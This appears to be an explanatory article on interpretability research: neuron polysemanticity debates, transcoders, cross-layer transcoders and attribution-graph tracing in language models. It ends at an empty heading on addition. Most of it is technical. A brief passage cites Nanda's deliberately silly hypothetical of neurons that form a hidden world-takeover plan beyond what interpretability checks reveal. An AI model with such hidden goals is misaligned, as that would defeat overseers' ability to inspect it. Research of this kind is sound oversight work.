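He attributes most of the remaining mixing to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that has learned to detect one thing extends during training to something similar, then to something similar to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last inputs look unrelated unless we know the middle step. When he retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and tracked the least legible neurons he could find, they had extended to related inputs in this way.

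Cammarata's estimates for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Some jobs are very specific. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that quotes the essay at length, includes a neuron for the feeling of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative.

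### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

GPT-2 XL allows the fairest comparison, because its neurons haven't changed since 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Because the network is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better inspection, a different criterion, or both.

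The 2023 project scored how well a short description predicted a neuron's activations, while the new estimates record a judgement about whether a neuron has a main function. A neuron can do well on one criterion and badly on the other.

A simplified Titanic neuron has an activation of 10 on one token about the Titanic, 5 on each of four tokens about other voyages, and 0 on three tokens about something else. Given the description "the Titanic", a simulator guesses 10 for the first token and 0 for the rest. The correlation between the guesses and the activations is 0.71, so the guesses account for only about half of the variation. A judge would probably still decide that the neuron responds mainly to one thing, sea voyages.

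A neuron can be polysemantic even when a single description predicts its activations perfectly. If a neuron responds equally to the names of months and to closing brackets, a simulator given the description "months or closing brackets" can predict every activation, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 1.

A low score can therefore mean that the neuron mixes unrelated things, that the description is too short, that the simulator isn't good enough, or that someone looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that the tools of 2023 could describe well, so the other 98.3% are not necessarily mixtures.

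The unit of counting also changed. GPT-2 XL has plain neurons, whereas Qwen3-32B has gated ones, and the audit counted each pole separately. Counting poles separately is reasonable, but it raises the percentage, because a gated neuron with one clear meaning per sign counts as two clean poles instead of one polysemantic neuron. *I Can See Everything* is right that 1.7% and 90% are not like-for-like figures, even though its author considers the essay an important update.

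### The technical companion

Cammarata promised a more detailed technical paper, which appeared on 10 November 2026 as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs.

For a given activation, they trace which earlier parts of the network caused it and which later neurons used it. They then group a neuron's activations by the similarity of these traces and call each group a mode, which largely avoids the question of whether a set of texts is "about" one thing. If months and brackets activated a neuron through different routes and affected different later neurons, it would have two modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that affects the network far more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic,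 such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for "Tornado".

This is a better criterion than a judge's sense of a common theme because it concerns what the network does with the activation. But "one mode that far outweighs the others" still allows rare second meanings, which could matter on the unusual inputs that someone checking a model for bad behaviour cares about.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions and then tested them in three ways:

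- A judge who had only the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and put simulated activations in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that the procedure could at best repair. This applies to strong activations only.
- Text written to fit a description could activate the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

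The first test is fairly easy because random passages hardly ever mention Colorado, so the explanation "American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado". Near misses, such as passages about Utah, would make it harder. The simulation result is more impressive because it counts the activations that affect the model's predictions. None of the three tests can rule out a mixture, because the explanation "Colorado or tornadoes" could pass all of them.

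Focusing on strong activations would be harmless if weak ones had no effect. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their neurons on every token, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, but the largest still needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Descriptions that cover only the top few percent of a neuron's activations probably leave out much more in these models than in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

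### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

For the "diy" neuron, the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" are related only through "diy". With enough intermediate steps, we could connect almost anything. For example, we could connect months to closing brackets through calendars, spreadsheets, and formulas. Unless we limit the number of steps, hardly any neuron would count as polysemantic.

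The essay came out before Nanda's criticism but partly anticipates it. Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on how he treats weak activations and what he counts as one thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages count separately. He doesn't think the answer matters much, and is more interested in why several things share a neuron. If the grouping is arbitrary, we can't infer the other meanings from one of them, but if the neuron grew from one meaning to the next, the others should be few and close in meaning. In the small samples he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, considering only strong activations.

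That explains well how networks learn. It is less helpful for tracing a computation, because the shared history of the two meanings doesn't tell us whether a later neuron uses the "diy" neuron for spelling or for home improvement. Cammarata suggests that such groupings probably cause the network no trouble, because it treats the meanings as similar. We can't tell whether it does by looking at the inputs, because that depends on how later neurons use the neuron.

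He also argues that neurons often seem polysemantic because the observer has missed what their inputs have in common. In a frontier language model he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, and he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". So failing to see a theme is poor evidence that there isn't one. However, an observer who keeps looking until a theme turns up will find some that the network doesn't use.

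Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that we may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that we understand all of it. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata expects the problem to shrink as researchers map more of a network, since every new explanation has to fit the ones around it. He calls it highly speculative to suggest that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

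### Telling a broad concept from a mixture

For the cat-and-car neuron, the two readings make different predictions:

| | V shape | No V shape |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat or car** | Both readings predict activation | Only the mixture predicts activation |
| **Anything else** | Only the V-shape reading predicts activation | Neither predicts activation |

Pool tables and bullet trains belong in the lower left cell and clearly support the V-shape explanation. The upper right cell is just as important. If the neuron detects only the shape, a cat curled into a ball should leave it inactive, and a cat's face should activate it no more than an equally sharp V on another object. A 30 October revision of the essay makes this test more important. According to Head Topics, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. A neuron could respond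 to the shape in general but more strongly to cats and cars.

Intermediate inputs also help distinguish a neuron that responds to one broad concept from one that responds to a mixture. For a broad concept, we would expect the activation to change gradually as we alter one kind of example into another, whereas a mixture should show two separate groups of activating inputs with little activation between them.

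Training history can distinguish recursive generalization from an accident of initialization. If a neuron grew from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself", copies of the model saved during training should show the meanings appearing in that order. If two concepts happened to start out on the same neuron, as in Lecomte's toy model, the neuron's links to both should strengthen from early on, without a stage that connects them. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow during training and found recursive generalization wherever he has looked, but he would need to show it for neurons that someone else picked at random.

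Neurons can also be tested by their outputs. Apart from sign and strength, a neuron writes the same vector every time, so a neuron with two unrelated purposes might be expected to promote two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That is real evidence against arbitrary mixing, but only in what neurons write, not in what activates them. The "John" neuron passes this test even though references to a password cracker and to an evangelist both activate it. Saying that this neuron has one job is a fair description of why the model produced "John", but not of what the model was representing when it did.

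Nanda complains about loose definitions, and researchers could measure that looseness by shuffling together strong examples from two unrelated poles and presenting them to the same judge as if they came from one pole. The share of these fakes that the judge accepts would show how lenient the criterion is. Suppose the judge recognizes every clean pole but also finds one main job in 80% of the fakes. In a network where only half of the poles were clean, the judge would then count 90% as clean (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8).

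## How the substitutes are built and trained

Transcoders descend from sparse autoencoders and have the same architecture. The two differ in what they learn to predict.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations from the model, such as an MLP layer's output, and rebuilds it from a few active features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write this in two steps, here with slightly different symbols:

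$$z = \phi(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The vector $x$ holds the model's activations. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ is the direction that one feature reads. The bias $b_{enc}$ shifts these readings, and the function $\phi$ sets most of them to zero. The result, $z$, contains the features' activations and is usually much longer than $x$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one feature writes. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector $b_{dec}$.

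Training adjusts the matrices and biases so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while few entries of $z$ are above zero. Without the second condition, the task would be trivial. For a vector with 4,096 entries, 8,192 ReLU features could copy the positive and negative parts of every entry. The copy would be perfect, but about half of the features would be active on every token, and we would learn nothing new from any of them.

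The encoder of an SAE trained on an MLP layer's output shows how to recognize a concept in that output, but not what in the layer's input produced it. To find out why a feature became active, a researcher has to trace it back through the original neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature tends to combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Earlier work avoided this by silencing units or by approximating the MLP layer with its gradient, but both methods describe a connection only on one particular text. Averaging over many texts gives a general figure, but it doesn't show how much the connection mattered on any one of them.

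### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the target. In their transcoder, $x$ is the input to the MLP layer and $\text{TC}(x)$ is a prediction of the layer's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

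The first term is the squared error of the prediction. In the second, $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the L1 penalty, which equals the sum of all feature activations because a ReLU keeps them from being negative. Researchers choose $\lambda$ in advance to set how much error they will accept in exchange for less activity. The original model stays fixed during training.

A transcoder is therefore an MLP layer of the older, plain kind, only much wider and mostly inactive. Its benefit shows up when we connect features in different layers. Suppose feature $i$ in an earlier layer has decoder vector $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer has encoder vector $e_j$. Leaving aside the rescaling of the stream, feature $i$ directly contributes

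$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to feature $j$'s input at the same token. If the dot product is 0.5 and $z_i$ is 4, the contribution is 2. The dot product is a fixed property of the two transcoders, and only $z_i$ depends on the text, so the formula gives both the general connection and its weight on this text. Paths through attention to other tokens take an extra step.

### Two neurons, three concepts

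A small example shows what a transcoder does with polysemantic neurons. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, which hold the strengths of three concepts: a month, a closing bracket and a dog breed. The MLP layer has two ReLU neurons and no biases. Neuron 1 has reading weights (3, 2, 1) and writes to the first output coordinate. Neuron 2 has reading weights (1, 2, 3) and writes to the second.

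| Concept at strength 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| Bracket | 2 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| Dog breed | 1 | 3 | (1, 3) |

Both neurons respond to all three concepts, but a transcoder can use three features, one for each concept. The first feature reads only the month coordinate and writes (3, 1), the second reads only the bracket coordinate and writes (2, 2), and the third reads only the dog coordinate and writes (1, 3). A month then activates one feature instead of two neurons, and the output is the same. If a month and a bracket occur together, the transcoder adds (3, 1) and (2, 2) to get (5, 3), as the original layer does.

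An SAE trained on the output could not always separate these cases. A token with a month and a dog breed, each at half strength, produces the same output as a bracket, (2, 2), so the SAE's features have to respond identically to both. The transcoder takes the input, where they differ.

The sparsity penalty favours this solution. With $\lambda = 0$, a transcoder that copied the two original neurons would also have zero loss. To compare the penalties fairly, we fix every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise a transcoder could halve its activations and double its decoder vectors, which would halve the penalty without changing the output. The two copied neurons then have activations that sum to 4 for every concept, while a single-purpose feature has an activation of only √10 ≈ 3.16 for a month or a dog breed and √8 ≈ 2.83 for a bracket. Any positive $\lambda$ therefore gives the three-feature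 solution a lower loss.

A larger $\lambda$ also weakens correct activations, because the penalty grows with activation strength. If the month feature has activation $a$, its loss on a month is $(3.16 - a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = 3.16 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 1$, the predicted output for a month shrinks from (3, 1) to about (2.53, 0.84), and the output for a bracket shrinks from (2, 2) to about (1.65, 1.65). At $\lambda = 6$, the bracket feature never activates, and the other two activate only weakly.

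We could instead add a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, however strong it is (the L0 penalty). This doesn't shrink activations, but a feature is worth activating only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. The reduction is 10 for a month or dog breed and 8 for a bracket, so at $\lambda = 9$ the transcoder drops brackets completely, although it still handles months and dog breeds perfectly. Weaker activations are dropped at lower values of $\lambda$. For example, a month at half strength contributes only 2.5 to the squared error, so the transcoder ignores it even at $\lambda = 3$. The average number of active features falls in both cases, which can look like an improvement unless we also check the error.

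The same trade-off appears in real training runs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) gradually raised the penalty while training a substitute for GPT-2, and the number of active features fell about a thousandfold. The share of variance the substitute reproduced peaked early and then declined, and more and more features went dead, meaning they stopped activating on any input.

### Features that write to several layers

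Separate transcoders for each layer can't represent a concept spread over several layers as one feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A concept that stays in the residual stream for many layers gets a new feature in each of them. In their illustration, two concepts persist through several layers and combine into a third. Separate dictionaries need 13 features to describe these three concepts.

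Their remedy was to share features between layers, and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues applies it to MLP outputs. A feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer $\ell$, with residual stream $x^\ell$, the feature activations are

$$z^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU leaves a reading unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ adds up contributions from this layer and every earlier one:

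$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

The matrix $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions that features of layer $\ell'$ write into layer $\ell$'s output. For layer 3, the sum has three terms, one each for the features of layers 1, 2 and 3. A layer 1 feature can write a different direction into each layer, but its activation is the same for all of them.

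If $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output, the model has $L$ layers and each layer has $N$ features, the loss is

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert\, z_i^\ell\right)$$

In the penalty, $z_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell\rVert$ is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating its decoder vectors. Multiplying the two prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to small inputs and then levels off at 1: tanh(0.1) is 0.10, tanh(1) is 0.76 and tanh(3) is 0.995. The constant $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off as activation grows. A strong activation therefore adds about as much to the penalty as a very strong one, so the total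 roughly tracks the number of active features. With $c = 1$, the pressure to shrink the month feature in our example is less than 1% of the pressure from an L1 penalty with the same $\lambda$.

During training, the features at every layer of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) read the original model's residual stream. When the CLT replaces all the MLP layers at once, later features read a stream that earlier features have altered. The later features therefore receive inputs unlike any in their training data, and errors can build up from layer to layer.

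### What each design choice costs

**Width.** A dictionary with too few features has to use the same feature for more than one concept. In the two-neuron example, two features could still reproduce every output exactly. One would read months at full strength and brackets at half strength and write (3, 1), and the other would read dogs at full strength and brackets at half strength and write (1, 3). But a bracket would then look like half a month plus half a dog breed. Adding a third feature for brackets fixes this. Nobody knows how many features are enough for a language model, and the dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku differ in size by a factor of 100. A wider dictionary takes more memory and computation, and its extra features may divide concepts more finely than a researcher wants.

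TopK is an alternative to the JumpReLU activation function. It keeps the $k$ largest readings for each token and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, it keeps the 5 and 4 from a set of readings of 5, 4 and 3, and the 0.3 and 0.2 from a set of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 would keep all of the first set and none of the second. TopK needs no sparsity penalty, and researchers know the number of active features in advance, but a simple token gets as many as a complicated one.

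JumpReLU adapts to the token, but it is harder to train. A small change in a threshold usually doesn't change which features are active, so the exact gradient is zero and cannot guide training. McDougall and colleagues instead train with an approximate gradient and a penalty that grows as the number of active features moves away from a chosen target. They consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives. Ameisen and colleagues also found a modest advantage for JumpReLU with the tanh penalty, but suspect that other combinations could work about as well.

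A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs a decoder for every pair of layers it connects, including each layer paired with itself. For a 16-layer model such as Llama 3.2 1B, that makes 136 decoder matrices, compared with 16 for separate single-layer transcoders. Draye and colleagues calculate that a CLT for this model with about 98,000 features per layer has 27.4 billion parameters. Their formula omits the decoders from a layer to itself, which would bring the total to about 30.6 billion. Separate transcoders with the same number of features would need about 6.4 billion, and the model itself has little more than one billion.

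Since only a few features are active on any token, efficient code can skip the decoder vectors of the rest. This saves more computation for a CLT because most of its parameters are in the decoders. A CLT may also need fewer features in total. Ameisen and colleagues report that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than separate transcoders on some measures and about as well on others.

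The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is shorter explanations. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. The CLT merged these steps into features at layer 1. This merging is convenient if the model just strengthened the same signal at each layer. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does the same, the CLT leaves out real steps, a risk that Lindsey and colleagues had pointed out.

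Using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) doesn't always improve the outputs. In an image model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds of transcoder behaved very similarly. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

**A linear shortcut.** Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a path that bypasses the features:

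$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ is the encoder, $W_2$ is the decoder, and the extra matrix $W_{skip}$ passes a linear function of the input straight to the output. A transcoder with this extra matrix is called a skip transcoder. The matrix is added because, near any given input, an MLP layer responds to changes in many independent directions, while a transcoder with 32 active features can respond to changes in at most 32. The skip path handles the part of the response that is the same for every input, so the features don't have to.

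The shortcut improved accuracy in tests. In Pythia 160M, a small model, swapping in an ordinary transcoder with 32 active features raised the model's loss by 1.23%, while a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. The skip transcoder's features also scored slightly higher on automated tests of interpretability.

These ratings cover only the features, not the computation that moved into $W_{skip}$. For example, the readings in our two-neuron layer are never negative, so the ReLUs change nothing and the layer is linear on these inputs. A skip path alone reproduces it exactly, and any sparsity penalty then switches off all three features. The substitute is perfect by both measures but no longer contains a month feature. Real MLP layers aren't linear, so a skip path alone can't reproduce them and the features are still needed. But if part of an answer depends on the skip path, explaining it requires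 interpreting a dense matrix, which Paulo and colleagues left for later work. They expect the skip path to help with tracing circuits, but they did not run circuit experiments.

Some errors in a layer's output hardly affect the model's predictions, so McDougall and colleagues gave a few of their dictionaries a short second round of training that also penalized the KL divergence from the original predictions. This favours features that affect those predictions. Draye and colleagues went further and tried to optimize directly for how much of a traced explanation runs through features rather than errors, but found training unstable and noisy.

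### Features that are too specific

Even a well-trained dictionary can have several narrow features where a researcher would expect one general one, a problem called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues tested for it with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A feature for "say 'during'" should be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them. Features in larger dictionaries tended to be less general.

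The all-twelve criterion is strict, because a feature with an independent 95% chance of responding to each such prompt would miss at least one of the twelve 46% of the time. The trend with dictionary size is better evidence of splitting, since occasional misses alone wouldn't explain why features become narrower as the dictionary grows. However, the test covers only one word in one model.

Feature absorption makes a general feature stay off on some inputs it should cover. Paulo and colleagues use an example from earlier work, in which one feature stands for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Suppose the L feature writes (1, 0) and the "lion" feature adds (0, 1), so together they write (1, 1) on "lion". The "lion" feature could instead write (1, 1) by itself, with the L feature off on that token. The output would be the same with one active feature instead of two, and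 an L1 penalty with decoder vectors of length 1 would fall from 2 to 1.41.

The general feature now means "starts with L, except for 'lion'". A description based on its strongest examples would probably miss the exception. A researcher who silenced the feature to test how the model spells "lion" would see no effect and could easily conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter.

Splitting can arise from the same incentive. For example, a feature for "during" in historical writing can write both the word and something about the context, which would otherwise take two active features. The narrow features may each be easy to interpret, but explanations are hard to compare across prompts because the same step may appear as different features each time. Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand into "supernodes", which they acknowledge takes a lot of work and probably loses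 information. The grouping also relies on a person's judgement of which features belong together, much as counting a neuron's meanings does.

Transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output instead of rebuilding activations, don't solve absorption. Paulo and colleagues found about as much of it in transcoders as in SAEs, though their measurements were noisy. Matryoshka training is more promising. It requires the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest. If that part contains the "starts with L" feature but not the "lion" feature, the general feature has to stay active on "lion". McDougall and colleagues used this method for their SAEs.

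### Open tools and the price of training

Researchers can download substitutes instead of training their own. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The transcoders that cover every layer have about 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer, with a target of 10 or 100 active per token, and are available with and without the skip path. McDougall and colleagues also trained some versions from several random starting points so that others can check which features recur. They released CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and one billion parameters.

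*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open library for tracing. Given a model and its transcoders, it computes how strongly each active feature directly affects later features and the output, and displays the result as a graph. Users can change a feature's activation to see what happens. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used the library in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, with open transcoders for five Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. A later update on Neuronpedia added support for TopK transcoders trained at Meta.

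Neuronpedia is an open-source website where people can look up the examples that activate a feature most strongly, steer a model with that feature, or draw a graph for their own prompt without programming. By 2026 it offered a search over 50 million features and other vectors, and it hosts Gemma Scope 2. For the newer models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the only dictionaries it lists are SAEs, which don't replace the MLP computation.

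Researchers can train CLTs for other models with the library of Draye and colleagues, which also handles automated descriptions and graphs. Their two runs give an idea of how many hours training takes on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Ameisen and colleagues provide estimates for two larger models.

| Model | Features in all layers | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3 million | 209 million | 41 |
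| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million | 307 million | 141 |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

From the third row to the fourth, training compute rises about eighteenfold, although the model is only about four times as large. The larger run also uses more features and more training text, and the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers.

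Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computation. Saving the original model's activations once is faster than recomputing them each time training needs them, but for the Llama run they took up about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 terabytes by storing the numbers less precisely and compressing them. This introduced an error, which they put at 12.5%, into the activations used for training.

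Anthropic trained the largest published CLT, built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 16 billion tokens. Outside researchers can't repeat the "during" test on that model because neither the model nor Anthropic's CLT training code is public. They could run the test on Gemma 3 1B, which has CLTs in two widths.

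## Case studies: tracing how a model answers a single prompt

Once researchers have trained a replacement model, they can use it to trace how the original model answered a particular prompt. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it may simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. The answer fits both explanations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt and found both a path through features for Texas and a shortcut that bypasses them. They found these paths in an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and their linear effects on each other and on the output.

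### Fitting the substitute to one prompt

Tracing the full replacement model can mislead because its errors build up from layer to layer. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely next token on only half of their test prompts. If the original predicts "Austin" and the replacement predicts "Houston", tracing the replacement explains the wrong answer.

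Researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they trace. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization factors (the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream) and the output of every MLP layer. The local model reuses the recorded attention patterns and normalization factors as constants. At each layer and token, it also adds back the part of the MLP output that the features fail to reproduce. If the true output is (3, 4) and the features produce (3, 3), the local model adds (0, 1), which appears in the attribution graph as an error node.

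The local model matches every activation and output of the original exactly, but only because the error nodes add back whatever the features miss. A substitute whose features never activated would match just as well. Its features would produce (0, 0), the error node would supply all of (3, 4), and the graph would explain nothing. So the exact match is no evidence that the substitute works the same way as the original.

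The error nodes are also correct only for the activations on which researchers measured them. Suppose an MLP layer computes |x|, and its substitute has a single feature, which computes 0.8 × ReLU(x). At x = 2, the feature produces 1.6 and the error node adds 0.4, for a total of 2. If we change x to 3 but keep the error node at 0.4, the local model returns 2.8 instead of 3. At x = −1, it returns 0.4 instead of 1. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

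An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any trace that reaches it stops there. In one failed case, a user asks Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing malware, and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, presumably because the replacement model had seen little text of this kind in training, so the graph can't show what activated the refusal features. Researchers can still measure how much of the graph avoids this problem, for example with the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the fraction of influence from the prompt's tokens to the answer that passes through no error node.

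### Edges that add up

Freezing attention and normalization makes the effects in the graph additive. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position and copies information from that position, transformed by a fixed matrix. The weights depend nonlinearly on the residual stream, but once they are frozen, for example at 0.5 for "Dallas", the head only multiplies by constants. Normalization likewise becomes division by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold.

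The stream that a feature $t$ reads is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A contribution can stay at the same token or travel through attention heads from an earlier one. If feature $s$ has activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and the matrix $P_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, the stream at $t$ is

$$x_t = \sum_s z_s\, P_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

Feature $t$ reads this stream with its encoder vector $e_t$. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the input to $t$ is

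$$h_t = e_t \cdot x_t = \sum_s z_s\,(e_t \cdot P_{s \to t}\, d_s)$$

The quantity in brackets is the virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$, so called because it combines many of the model's own weights. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by this weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

The same formula applies to tokens and error nodes, with their own vector in place of $d_s$ and an activation of 1. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has several decoder vectors, so its edge to $t$ sums the contributions from every layer it writes to before $t$.

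Suppose a feature on "Dallas" has an activation of 4, and two attention heads carry its output to the last token. For the first head, the share taken from "Dallas" is 0.5, and the dot product of the transformed decoder vector with the target's encoder is 0.3. For the second head, these values are 0.25 and 0.2. The virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the edge is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

If the target receives 0.8 from the "Dallas" feature, 0.25 from a token and 0.15 from an error node, its total input is 1.2. This is above its threshold of 1.0, so it activates. According to the graph, removing the "Dallas" feature would stop the target from activating, because its input would drop to 0.4. Removing the token would also stop it, even though the token's edge is less than a third as large, because the input would drop to 0.95. Removing the error node would not, because the input would still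 be 1.05. The size of an edge is therefore an incomplete guide to what would happen if we removed it.

These predictions are about the local replacement model. Hanna and Ameisen note that its direct effects are exact but don't include any influence a feature has on attention patterns. Perturbation experiments are needed to test whether the original network would respond in the same way.

### From millions of edges to a diagram

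Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Most have little to do with the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The three edges in the example become shares of 67%, 21% and 12%. If the target in turn supplies 30% of the input to the answer "Austin", the "Dallas" feature has an influence of 0.67 × 0.30, or 20%, along this path. With the shares arranged in a matrix $M$, the following sum covers paths of every length:

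$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

A node's total influence on the output is the sum of its influence through direct edges, through paths with one node in between, and so on. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by this total and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80% of the influence. It then drops the weakest remaining edges, which together account for about 2% of the influence that is left. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these cut-offs arbitrary. On one acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes, while a laxer setting left 236.

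Because influence is calculated from absolute values, pruning may keep features that make no difference to the answer. If a feature promotes an answer along one path and suppresses it equally along another, its net effect is zero, but both paths count towards its influence.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates, so the researchers group nodes by hand into supernodes. For example, the 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features on "Digital" respond to that word in different contexts and with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so it makes sense to group them. It might not make sense in a prompt where capitalization mattered.

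Some groups of features are looser. In the graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". A labeled supernode in a published diagram can therefore contain features that are themselves polysemantic. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of perturbations, so they couldn't regroup features to fit the results.

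Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Automation would make the groups repeatable, but they could still be wrong for a given prompt.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

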